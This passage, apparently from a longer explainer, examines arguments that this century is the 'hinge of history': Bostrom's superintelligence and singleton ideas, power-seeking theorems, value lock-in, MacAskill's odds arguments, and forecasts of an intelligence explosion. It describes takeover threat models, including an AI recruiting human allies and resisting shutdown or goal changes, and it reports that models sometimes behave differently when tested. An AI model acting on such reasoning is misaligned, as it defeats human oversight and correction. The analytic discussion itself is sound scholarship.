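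An AI might easily find human help. One member of the reading group compared a decisive advantage to the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others objected that the Spanish had also brought diseases and recruited large numbers of local allies. Years later, Kokotajlo added in the thread that an AI might recruit allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

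A project with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the world. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because people are averse to risk. Few governments would accept a 50 per cent chance of destruction for a 50 per cent chance of ruling the world, but a machine that cared only about the resources it could win might accept those odds.

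### What counts as a singleton?

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody helped to enforce. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that humanity would eventually form one.

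A singleton could stop arms races, which is one way superintelligence might end the time of perils. But a bad singleton would have no outside rivals to overtake it and no better-run country for its people to flee to or learn from. Bostrom suggested that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton "perpetually stable". Even a stable government can change its policies, though, and a democratic world republic might adopt new aims after every election. The fifth step therefore requires a singleton that nobody can overthrow and whose goals stay the same.

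### Why might its goals differ from ours?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a very intelligent being need not be wise or kind. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. A machine could have all of these skills, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

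Bostrom borrows another example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, so even if some goals are irrational or immoral, greater intelligence need not remove them. The example shows only that such minds are possible, not how likely people are to build one.

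His other thesis, "instrumental convergence", is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful. A machine can't count sand after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a machine with a new goal might stop counting. More intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help it count.

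Even a modest goal can have this effect. A machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it really had made 32. Once a machine could build spacecraft that copy themselves, it could settle much of the universe by launching one successful probe. Bostrom warns that the reasoning becomes more complicated when an agent may face other powerful agents, so it applies best to a machine that has already become a singleton.

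In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. An agent might also pursue power without wanting enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

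In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that intelligent machines would tend to seek power. In a simplified version of their argument, a machine can switch itself off permanently, or stay on and choose among nine other states. Across all the ways of shuffling the values of these ten states, "off" has the highest value only a tenth of the time. Most sets of values therefore give the machine a reason to stay on and keep the other states available.

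Thorstad answers by imagining "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which a machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics suggests that most machines would end up there, which would give people an easy way to make machines safe. If machines would obviously not behave like that, then counting their options is a poor way to predict what they will do. Thorstad argues that their behaviour depends on the values they learn in training. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and he doesn't think he has that preference just by luck.

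This is a convincing objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad's evidence about training is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that a machine can understand human values without anyone coding them in. But a machine could understand what people want and still have other goals, which is the possibility the orthogonality thesis describes. Kokotajlo told Douthat that models sometimes behave differently when they think somebody is testing them, so a good answer to a question like Thorstad's proves little. Still, a model that deceives its testers doesn't necessarily have the goal of ruling the world, and Thorstad is right to ask for evidence of such a goal.

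The hinge claim could be true even if no AI seeks power for itself. An obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to the people who controlled it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, includes a takeover by those people among the dangers, alongside a takeover by AI.

### How could values last for millions of years?

The hinge claim depends on only part of Bostrom's argument. It requires that advanced AI arrive reasonably soon and make some set of values or distribution of power permanent. This could happen without a sudden intelligence explosion, a single winner or a hostile machine.

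Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that machines with general intelligence could remove many of the weaknesses that kept past regimes from lasting for ever. Rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and rivals or rebels overthrew them. With computers, an institution can store a detailed record of someone's values, or an entire AI that holds them, and keep copies in many places to compare and correct errors. When the AIs running the institution face a new question, they can consult an unaltered copy. If their values start to drift, the institution can restart them from that copy.

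The institution would still need protection from outside threats. The paper supposes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. The institution could then pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. A slow transition with many competing AI systems could also end in lock-in, since the powers would act together.

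The paper makes a good case that lock-in may be possible, but a much weaker one that it will happen. Countries that disagree about most things would have to agree on what to preserve, and they might insist on being able to change their minds. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this is the most important century. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his co-authors supply much of the missing technical argument, but we can still only guess how governments and companies would behave.

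The speed of the transition matters for MacAskill's stricter version of the claim, which is about people living today. If lock-in came after 300 years of gradual change, the people alive then might have far more influence than anyone now. If lock-in came soon after full automation in 2040, Erdil's median date, money invested now at 5 per cent would only double by then. A donor would gain little by waiting, and nothing from a fund meant to last 200 years.

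### Which of Bostrom's assumptions have held?

Bostrom expected AI to reach superintelligence before genetic enhancement or copies of human brains, and AI is now far ahead of both. He also saw a "non-trivial chance" that human-level AI would arrive considerably before mid-century, which now looks prudent. The leading AI projects are months apart, as rivals were in many of the earlier technology races he studied.

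Bostrom was less accurate about who would build superintelligence and how. He thought a small team might put together the final pieces from published research without the authorities noticing. Instead, some of the world's most closely watched companies lead the field, and more than a billion people already use AI.

In 2012 Bostrom also thought it would probably be easier to build a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi than one with human-like values. Developers now train models on huge amounts of human writing, and Kokotajlo doubts that the models have a "goal slot" where someone could write in a single aim. This makes developers less likely to build a machine with such a narrow goal by accident, but it also makes a model's goals harder to discover.

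The assumptions about an intelligence explosion and a decisive lead remain untested. AI is speeding up AI research, but no company has yet gained a lead that its rivals cannot close.

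## Is it too improbable that we live at the hinge?

MacAskill argues that if humanity has a vast future, almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so we are extremely unlikely to be the most influential people of all. He doubts that arguments like Bostrom's could ever be strong enough to overcome that improbability. Unlike the earlier objections, his doesn't depend on particular steps in the argument, such as whether the danger will pass or whether one AI project could pull ahead.

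Bostrom supplied many of the tools for this debate. Before he turned to superintelligence, he worked on how people should reason about their own place in the world.

### The odds against it

MacAskill's version of the claim compares the influence of people alive today with that of everyone in a vast human future. To make the claim definite, he suggests asking whether we are among the million most influential people.

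He starts with a prior, the probability of the claim before considering the evidence about nuclear weapons or AI. He derives it from the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom formulated in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Under this assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their "reference class", the group they count as being like themselves. For example, someone in Scotland who knows nothing about their own sense of humour should put their chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. In general, if *n* people will ever live, the chance of being among the top *m* is *m*/*n*.

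MacAskill estimates, as Bostrom does, that there will be 10¹⁶ people if humanity stays on Earth. If it also settles 0.1 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people at each, the total rises to 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of drawing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

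Evidence can overcome a low prior, and the Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence has to be. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

Bayes factor = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

Multiplying the old odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter wrongly defines the Bayes factor as the odds on the claim after the evidence has come in, which already include the prior.) Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 means raising the odds from about 1:100 million to 1:9. That takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million.

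For comparison, he says that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The case for the hinge consists of informal arguments about the future, and few outside critics had examined them closely when he wrote. He sees no reason to give them much more weight than a good trial, let alone three million times as much.

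### A suspicious conclusion

People accept very improbable things all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people who see the cards believe it. MacAskill answers that the hinge claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. Suppose the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, from two to ace. A shuffled deck is as likely to produce this order as any other, but a better explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Even a dealer who had put the chance of forgetting to shuffle at one in a million should conclude, on seeing the cards, that they forgot.

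Likewise, people who conclude that they are among the most influential who will ever live should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. MacAskill names two biases that could cause one. The first is salience. People see what is happening around them, but they take past upheavals for granted and can't picture future technologies and institutions. The second is confirmation bias. People who want the world to do more about extinction, including, he says, Parfit and himself, have a motive to overstate the danger.

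His example of salience is Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC, who urged his ruler to crush the rival states immediately because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The moment did turn out to be pivotal for China, though hardly for the whole human future. Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC and founded the first Chinese empire, and although the dynasty soon fell, later rulers kept reviving the empire for two thousand years.

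People have also failed to notice that they were living at an important time. A commenter on MacAskill's forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) pointed out that Lucretius and Newton both noticed how many inventions were recent, but took this as a sign that civilisation was young and still catching up, and saw nothing special about their own time. MacAskill replied that such misses are no reason to believe that we live at the most influential time, as long as false alarms are common too.

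He tried to quantify the false alarms. Suppose that people at the real hinge would certainly see signs of it, and that people in one out of every hundred other centuries would mistakenly see equally convincing signs. Early Christians and people living through the Reformation or the world wars might have made this mistake. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. The one-in-a-hundred rate is a guess, but the method is sound, and it limits how much any impression of living at a special time can prove.

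### What if we are the last generation?

Mogensen replies that MacAskill is assessing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present mattered because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives, since it places us near the start of an enormous future. If we knew that his version was true, we would know that humanity was not about to die out, and preventing extinction would no longer be urgent.

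Mogensen suggests a repair. The claim should require only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone can believe while also thinking that extinction is quite likely. This changes the prior. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions. If we knew *N*, the self-sampling assumption would make the chance of being in the top million 1/*N*. Since we don't, we have to work out 1/*N* for every possible future and then average the results, weighting each future by its probability:

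prior = E(1/*N*), which is not the same as 1/E(*N*)

Here E is the expected value. The two formulas can give very different answers, because long futures dominate the average of *N* and short ones dominate the average of 1/*N*.

Mogensen supposes that there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. In that case *N* is 7,700 and 1/*N* is about 0.00013. Multiplying by 10 per cent gives 0.000013, so the prior is at least about 1 in 77,000, even if every other possible future adds nothing. If the remaining 90 per cent goes to a future with a trillion trillion people, the wrong formula, 1/E(*N*), gives a prior of about one in a million trillion. The right formula gives one more than ten trillion times higher.

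William Kiely had made the same point about centuries in a comment on the 2019 post. If this century is humanity's last, it must also be the most influential century still to come, so it is at least as likely to be the most influential as it is to be the last. With a constant extinction risk of 1 per cent per century, Kiely calculated a prior of about 4.7 per cent for the present one. MacAskill conceded that he had used the wrong kind of average. But he said that being the most influential person matters much less in a small population than in a huge one, so people deciding what to do should think only about futures with many people in them.

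This reply has some force, because if humanity is about to end, somebody still ranks first in influence even if nobody can prevent extinction. But Kiely answered that a future that turns out to be short might have been long. If people could have prevented extinction and didn't, they still had an enormous opportunity. Whether we have such an opportunity depends on facts about weapons, diseases and AI, which we can't learn by counting people.

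Mogensen's correction doesn't make the claim likely. Going from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 would still take a Bayes factor of about 8,600. The probability is low partly because MacAskill considers only the top million people, and even in the last generation only one person in 7,700 could be among them. Kiely gets a much higher probability by asking about a whole century.

### Should the chance fall over time?

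In the comments on the 2019 post, Toby Ord rejected MacAskill's prior, under which people in the distant future are no less likely to be decisive than people today. Ord thinks the probability should fall over time, because some decisive events, such as extinction or value lock-in, can happen only once.

He got his numbers from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events whose probability nobody knows. If something has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century is about 1 in 2,000, or half that on a variant Ord prefers. He also thinks we should measure history in lives rather than years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance this century to 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on the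 variant.

MacAskill had several objections:

- By Laplace's rule, the first person who ever lived had a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow.
- The answer changes if we start counting from the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution.
- If only three people ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to ½ + ⅙ + ¹⁄₁₂, or three-quarters, although one of them must be.
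- The rule gives humanity only 1 chance in 2,001 of getting through its first 2,000 centuries without a decisive event.

Ord answered that he would use the rule only when nobody knows how many people there will be, or when an event rules out its own repetition. He wouldn't use it to find the strongest person in a population of known size. He admitted that the last objection "reflects poorly on the prior", though he didn't think it was fatal. MacAskill also noted that he and Ord were estimating different things, since a decisive event could happen this century without anyone being able to influence it.

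Ord's 5 per cent is therefore hard to defend, but his more general point, that earlier people are more likely to be influential, holds up better. MacAskill agreed with it and objected only to how steeply Ord's prior falls. Ord also argued that MacAskill's prior is implausible because it implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in during the next century, even after we have looked at the evidence.

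Ord compared this with a story of Bostrom's, which Mogensen (2019) retells in *Doomsday rings twice*. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies that the universe contains a trillion times as many observers. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is almost certain to be right. Bostrom was criticising a different rule from the one MacAskill uses, but the worry is similar. It would be odd if we could learn from a count of future people that no virus will kill everyone and no computer will take over the work of improving itself.

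### The doomsday argument

MacAskill's argument resembles the older doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. The doomsday argument uses a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births. Mogensen illustrates it by supposing that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and he puts our birth rank at about 60 billion. A randomly chosen person is 1,000 times more likely to have exactly that rank if the total is 100 billion. Someone who began with 5 per cent confidence in the smaller total should therefore end up with about 98 per cent, and expect humanity to die out fairly soon.

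In the doomsday argument, our birth rank is evidence that the future is probably short. MacAskill instead assumes a long future and concludes that we are probably not among its most influential people.

Philosophers can also reject the doomsday argument without rejecting MacAskill's. The "self-indication assumption" holds that your own existence is evidence for possibilities in which more people exist. It multiplies the odds of the larger total, 100 trillion people, by 1,000 relative to the smaller one. This exactly cancels the effect of birth rank and returns the chance of early extinction to 5 per cent. MacAskill accepts this assumption. It doesn't affect his own argument, because even if we knew how many people will ever live, we would still have to ask whether we are among the most influential.

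Mogensen combines the two arguments. Suppose 10 billion people live during the time of perils and are more important than anyone else. They make up 10 per cent of humanity if 100 billion people ever live, but only 0.01 per cent if 100 trillion do. Learning that you are one of them therefore favours the short future by a factor of 1,000, which again raises its probability from 5 per cent to 98. Mogensen thinks the original doomsday argument fails, because people who already know where and when they live learn nothing more from their birth rank. He argues that the version based on importance doesn't share this flaw. But we can avoid its grim conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the distant future, which is also MacAskill's conclusion.

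Bostrom has a different objection to the doomsday argument. He trusts reasoning from the self-sampling assumption only if it gives the same answer for very different reference classes, and the doomsday argument does not. MacAskill's argument seems to have the same weakness. It puts us in the same class as people who may live around other stars a million years from now. If we compared ourselves only with people who lived before anyone settled space, the class would be far smaller, and its size alone wouldn't tell us how many of the most influential people belonged to it. Mogensen isn't persuaded by Bostrom's objection, since anyone who reasons from frequencies has to choose a reference class.

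A more serious problem for MacAskill is that, if the future is long, we are already extraordinary because we live so early. Out of a trillion trillion people, the chance of being among the first 100 billion or so is about 1 in 10 trillion. Most of the improbability he describes therefore comes from our dates of birth, not from Bostrom's claims about AI. If the million most influential people all belong to that early group, a random member of the group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them.

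*Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (Shlegeris, 2020) defends the idea that some early times in human history are pivotal. A small population on one planet can decide the future for everybody who comes later, and people who have since spread across a galaxy cannot go back and change how it began.

A reader of the 2019 post argued that our being so early in history itself needs explaining. We might just be extremely lucky. If not, either early people have less influence than they seem to, or we are not really early, because the future is short or we live in a simulation.

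### Could we be in a simulation?

In 2003 Bostrom argued that at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before reaching technological maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs many detailed simulations of people like its ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. We can't tell from the argument which is true, as he explains in *Nick Bostrom*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast.

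In his 2019 post, MacAskill applies this to the hinge. Historians today study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and our descendants might likewise simulate the most important period in history far more often than others. If so, seeming to live at the hinge is evidence that we live in a simulation. Living in a simulation would weaken the case for preventing extinction, because a simulated world probably has a short future anyway, and its makers could run another.

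MacAskill was reluctant to put much weight on this and thought it more likely that some of the arguments for the hinge were weak. One commenter warned against counting the same evidence twice, since much of the original argument's force already comes from the idea that our descendants would find early humans especially interesting to simulate.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, replied that simulations would make little difference even if they were common. Suppose the real people at the hinge can affect 10⁶⁰ future people, and their descendants simulate them 10⁵⁰ times. People in a less important period can affect 10⁵⁵ and are simulated 10⁴² times. Simulated people can change little beyond their own lives, so the real people still have nearly all the influence, and those at the hinge have the most. If everyone who seems to live at the hinge makes the same decision, that includes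 the real people there.

The answer is different for someone who counts only the effects of their own decision. On Shulman's numbers, a person who seems to live at the hinge has about 1 chance in 10⁵⁰ of being real, and so can expect to affect 10¹⁰ people. A person in the less important period can expect to affect 10¹³, a thousand times more. But 10¹⁰ is still more than the number of people alive today, so the simulation argument may make the hinge less important to such a person, but not unimportant. Someone who accepts Bostrom's account of superintelligence can therefore take the coincidence seriously without giving up the account.

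### The next thousand years

A donor deciding whether to spend or save doesn't need to compare our time with all of history. Greg Lewis, another commenter on the 2019 post, pointed out that the relevant comparison is with the people to whom we could pass on our resources. Those might be people in the next thousand years or so, but hardly people a million years from now.

MacAskill accepts this and considers a narrower claim, that we are among the most influential people who will live in the coming millennium. He still thinks it unlikely, partly because most of what makes our time unusual may also be true of the next few centuries. He adds that Bostrom and Yudkowsky can't limit themselves to the narrower claim, because on their view the arrival of superintelligence decides everything that follows. MacAskill is right about that, but a donor doesn't need to settle whether Bostrom and Yudkowsky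 are right about the next billion years.

The restricted claim starts from a much higher prior. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* supposes that the next thousand years contain one 20-year period in which donors should spend their money instead of saving it. The chance that we are living in that period is then 1 in 50. Raising it to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of only about 5, not much more than MacAskill's single trial provides.

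The table below applies his reasoning about false alarms to three of these priors. It assumes that people who really lived at such a time would certainly see signs of it.

| Claim | Prior | Probability if 1 in 10 other periods would look just as special | Probability if 1 in 100 would |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential people, with 100 trillion still to come | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
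| We are among the million most influential people still to live, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 770 |
| We live in the best 20 years of the next thousand for spending money | 1 in 50 | 17% | 67% |

In the first two rows the prior is so low that the claim stays very improbable whatever the rate of false alarms. In the last row the claim is probably false or probably true depending on that rate. MacAskill's astronomical odds therefore don't settle whether to spend now or save, but his warning about people like Li Si still matters. Anyone who thinks this is the time to act needs evidence that would rarely turn up in an ordinary period.

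In the 2019 post, after allowing for the ways our time is unusual, MacAskill put the chance that we live at the most influential time ever at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. He called this range "very made-up and very unstable". He still found it plausible that people should put significant resources into whatever would be best if the claim were true, whether its probability was 30 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

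## What sets this century apart, and why did MacAskill change his mind?

MacAskill started from long odds, but in the same chapter he accepted that two unusual facts about our time count strongly against them: humanity still lives on one planet, and its economy is growing at a rate that can't last. In 2020 he thought these facts pointed to the next few thousand years rather than to people alive now. By 2025 he was arguing that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade, and he told an interviewer that the next five or ten years "really are a special time".

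### One small planet

If people ever settle the galaxy, almost everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation spread over many stars. MacAskill gives several reasons why people living before then could have unusual influence. A single disaster can reach everybody. The world economy is tiny compared with a galactic civilisation's, so any sum of money is a much larger share of the total. A new idea can also reach nearly everyone almost at once, whereas a message would take four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

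He sees little danger from asteroids. The chance of a major collision is about one in a hundred million per year, astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The points about size and distance hold up better, but they will stay true for so long that someone born in the year 5000 might be as well placed to influence the future as we are. MacAskill thinks people may remain mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even if they settled the solar system, they could still talk to one another easily, since light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour.

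### Growth that can't last

MacAskill considers rapid growth the strongest argument that we live at the hinge of history. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. He calculates that if it grew by only 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

He credits the argument to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2009) concluded in *Limits to growth* that present growth rates could not physically continue for ten thousand years. By his figures, which appear in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, an economy that kept doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ over those ten thousand years, while the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

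The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter, and that people might one day live in simulated utopias that keep getting better without using more atoms. Caplan is right that value can grow faster than the use of materials. But 2 per cent growth for 10,000 years would make the economy 10⁸⁶ times as valuable as it is today, and it is hard to imagine any experience, real or simulated, that much better than ours.

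Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, built a larger case on Hanson's argument in 2021. In *This Can't Go On*, he calculates that 2 per cent growth would use up the galaxy's atoms in about 8,200 years, even if each atom supported an economy as big as today's. The economy can therefore grow at this century's rate for at most about 82 more centuries, unless it shrinks a great deal in between. Karnofsky later conceded on his blog, Cold Takes, that this was never "a mathematical proof", but he asked why anyone would expect such steady growth to last for thousands of years.

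The limit would arrive much sooner if growth sped up:

| How often the economy doubles | Longest it could continue, on Karnofsky's figures |
|---|---|
| Every 35 years (2% growth) | About 8,200 years |
| Every year | About 250 years |
| Every month | About 20 years |

If growth continues at today's rate, the period of fast growth will be longer than recorded history. But most of the change that will ever happen could fall within one lifetime if growth accelerates enough.

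### The most important century

In *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky argues that such an acceleration is likely. For most of history, he says, more food meant more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. A couple of centuries ago, population growth began to level off, and extra wealth made people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do scientific research would restart the loop, because extra wealth could pay for more AIs to do research. Karnofsky thought people would more likely than not build such AI this century.

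Karnofsky also tries to make the conclusion seem less strange. Even someone who thinks humanity will not start settling the galaxy for another 100,000 years must accept that we live in the very brief period before life spreads through a mostly lifeless galaxy. This is a good reply to people who reject the idea only because it sounds wild. But it supports a claim about the era, and he relies on his forecasts about AI to argue that this century in particular is special.

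Some of Karnofsky's other evidence is weaker. Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery begins in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky admits that reference books may favour the recent past, which is the salience bias MacAskill warned about. He also lists full automation as a weak point of the series, because he could have said more about how much of the work AI must take over.

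Karnofsky says he has "few-to-no claims to originality". He traces much of his thinking to conversations with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and calls the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky very influential in general.

### Will later people do better?

MacAskill also gave a positive argument that the most influential people are yet to be born. He asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 who wants to do good with some money. This person probably believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. They knew nothing of the risk from asteroids and could have done nothing about it. Worst of all, in MacAskill's view, people of the time celebrated torture and thought slavery was natural. This person would have done better to save the money for us.

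The comparison also holds, though less clearly, for someone in 1970. Scientists had not yet developed the idea of nuclear winter, population ethics was not a serious field, and there was little anyone could do about the risks from AI. If our knowledge and morals keep improving, people in 2200 should be able to spend our money better than we can. Parfit himself thought that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and had high hopes for it. MacAskill points out that this hope is in tension with the claim that we live at the hinge.

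Suppose we have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right project and our successors have an 80 per cent chance. If the right project is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing, passing on the money raises its expected value from 0.6 to 0.8. If investment also increases the money's share of the world economy sevenfold, as in MacAskill's example of a 200-year fund, our opportunities would have to be more than nine times as good as our successors' to justify spending now.

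MacAskill doesn't think people should wait for ever. Learning will eventually slow down, and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence.

Mogensen objects that the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but he seems to count changing a society's values as spending. A natural solution would be to count anything done for the sake of the distant future as investment, but that would include preventing extinction, and longtermists would no longer have to choose between spending and investing.

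Mogensen also shows that growing influence is not in itself a reason to save. Suppose that spending a sum directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 today, and that the same is true of investing it. Influence has risen a hundredfold, but spending and investing are still equally good. He adds that MacAskill mostly compares the past with the present and says little about whether influence was already rising before. MacAskill's evidence may show only that our own time is unusually influential, and his low prior for that claim gives us reason to doubt it.

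These objections make it hard to infer a trend from history. But we may still be as badly mistaken as people were in 1600, which is a reason to let later generations correct us.

### Give now or later?

Neither living on a single planet nor living through fast growth is unique to people alive today. MacAskill reasons that anyone who sees even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should think it at least 10 per cent likely that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. That is vastly more than one in a million trillion. But 10,000 years contain 100 centuries, and if the 10 per cent is divided equally among them, this century's chance is 1 in 1,000. That is the bottom of the range he gave in 2019.

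A donor who is convinced only by these two arguments should probably still save.

The decision also depends on the risk that humanity dies out or someone locks in their values before saved money is spent, which would make the money worthless. Trammell's model treats this risk separately from influentialness, as something that reduces the value of later spending. Suppose money earns 5 per cent a year, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the opportunity to use it disappears. A donor who waits ten years can then expect to do only 57 per cent as much good as by giving at once. If the annual chance is 1 per cent, the donor can expect to do 47 per cent more good by waiting. The case for giving now therefore depends heavily on how soon something irreversible might happen, and MacAskill's expectations about that changed.

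### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published in March 2025, argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold. This is because each year more efficient software lets AI companies run about ten times as many AI systems of the same ability on the same hardware, and the companies also have about 2.5 times as much hardware. This growth makes little difference to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research, but once AI does as much as people, the total starts to grow almost as fast as AI research effort.

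Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder and researchers duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take at least 600 times as much research effort. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (A later passage gives ten billion for seemingly the same scenario, but even the smaller figure is a thousand times what they need.) The forecast therefore doesn't depend on Bostrom's intelligence explosion or on one project leaving all the others behind, though it does depend on AI matching human researchers, which they think is likely within two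 decades.

The allowance for experiments is the least certain part. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, MacAskill said that an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. The paper accounts for such delays by treating progress as the sum of what happens in every field, so mathematics and computer science could race ahead while medicine lagged. AI's later successes in mathematics are consistent with this. But MacAskill said that knowing all of mathematics might matter less to the world than the atomic bomb did. A century's worth of progress mostly in such fields could change weapons, medicine and political power much less than the last century did.

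The paper illustrates the problem of speed with a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast. The bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

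Such a decade would force people to make decisions about what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "grand challenges". One is an AI takeover. People could also use AI to develop new weapons, such as engineered diseases or insect-sized drones. A large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly drone for every person on Earth. A dictator with a loyal robot army would no longer need soldiers' support. The first country to exploit the resources of space might never lose its lead. People would also have to decide whether AI systems deserve rights, and how to reason together when AI can produce persuasive arguments for anything.

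The paper argues that even if developers can align AI, meaning make it pursue the goals they intend, people could still make lasting mistakes on other issues. It therefore rejects the common view that everything depends on alignment.

### What changed his mind?

In the interview, Rob Wiblin reminded MacAskill of his earlier scepticism. MacAskill answered that since writing that piece, which he dated to 2017 but had published in 2019, he had been informally comparing two ways of predicting the future. Someone taking the "outside view" starts from how rarely something happens and expects long-term trends to continue. MacAskill had done this when he argued from low odds. Someone taking the "inside view" looks at how the thing works and follows the reasoning even to a strange conclusion. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus cases seriously could see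 that life was about to change dramatically.

MacAskill thinks the inside view did better on the pandemic, when a vaccine would arrive, solar power and AI progress, especially when certain people in his own community used it. But he wishes he had made the comparison more formally. He chose the examples afterwards, and he may have remembered the successes and forgotten the failures. He also acknowledges that superforecasters do not share many of his new views.

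The evidence about AI had also improved. By 2025, models did fairly well on tests of machine-learning research skill, and researchers had documented how quickly computing power and efficiency were growing. MacAskill added that investment in AI is rising so fast that the next five to ten years should bring more progress than any other decade. AI can go from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one only once. This argument resembles Hanson's about growth, but it picks out a decade instead of several thousand years.

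Bostrom also influenced what MacAskill chose to work on. MacAskill attended the seminars for *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and thought the subject was "pie-in-the-sky" and unlikely to have much impact. He now says he was wrong and that the book's ideas have been enormously influential, although most people who use them don't know where they came from.

### Does this answer his own objections?

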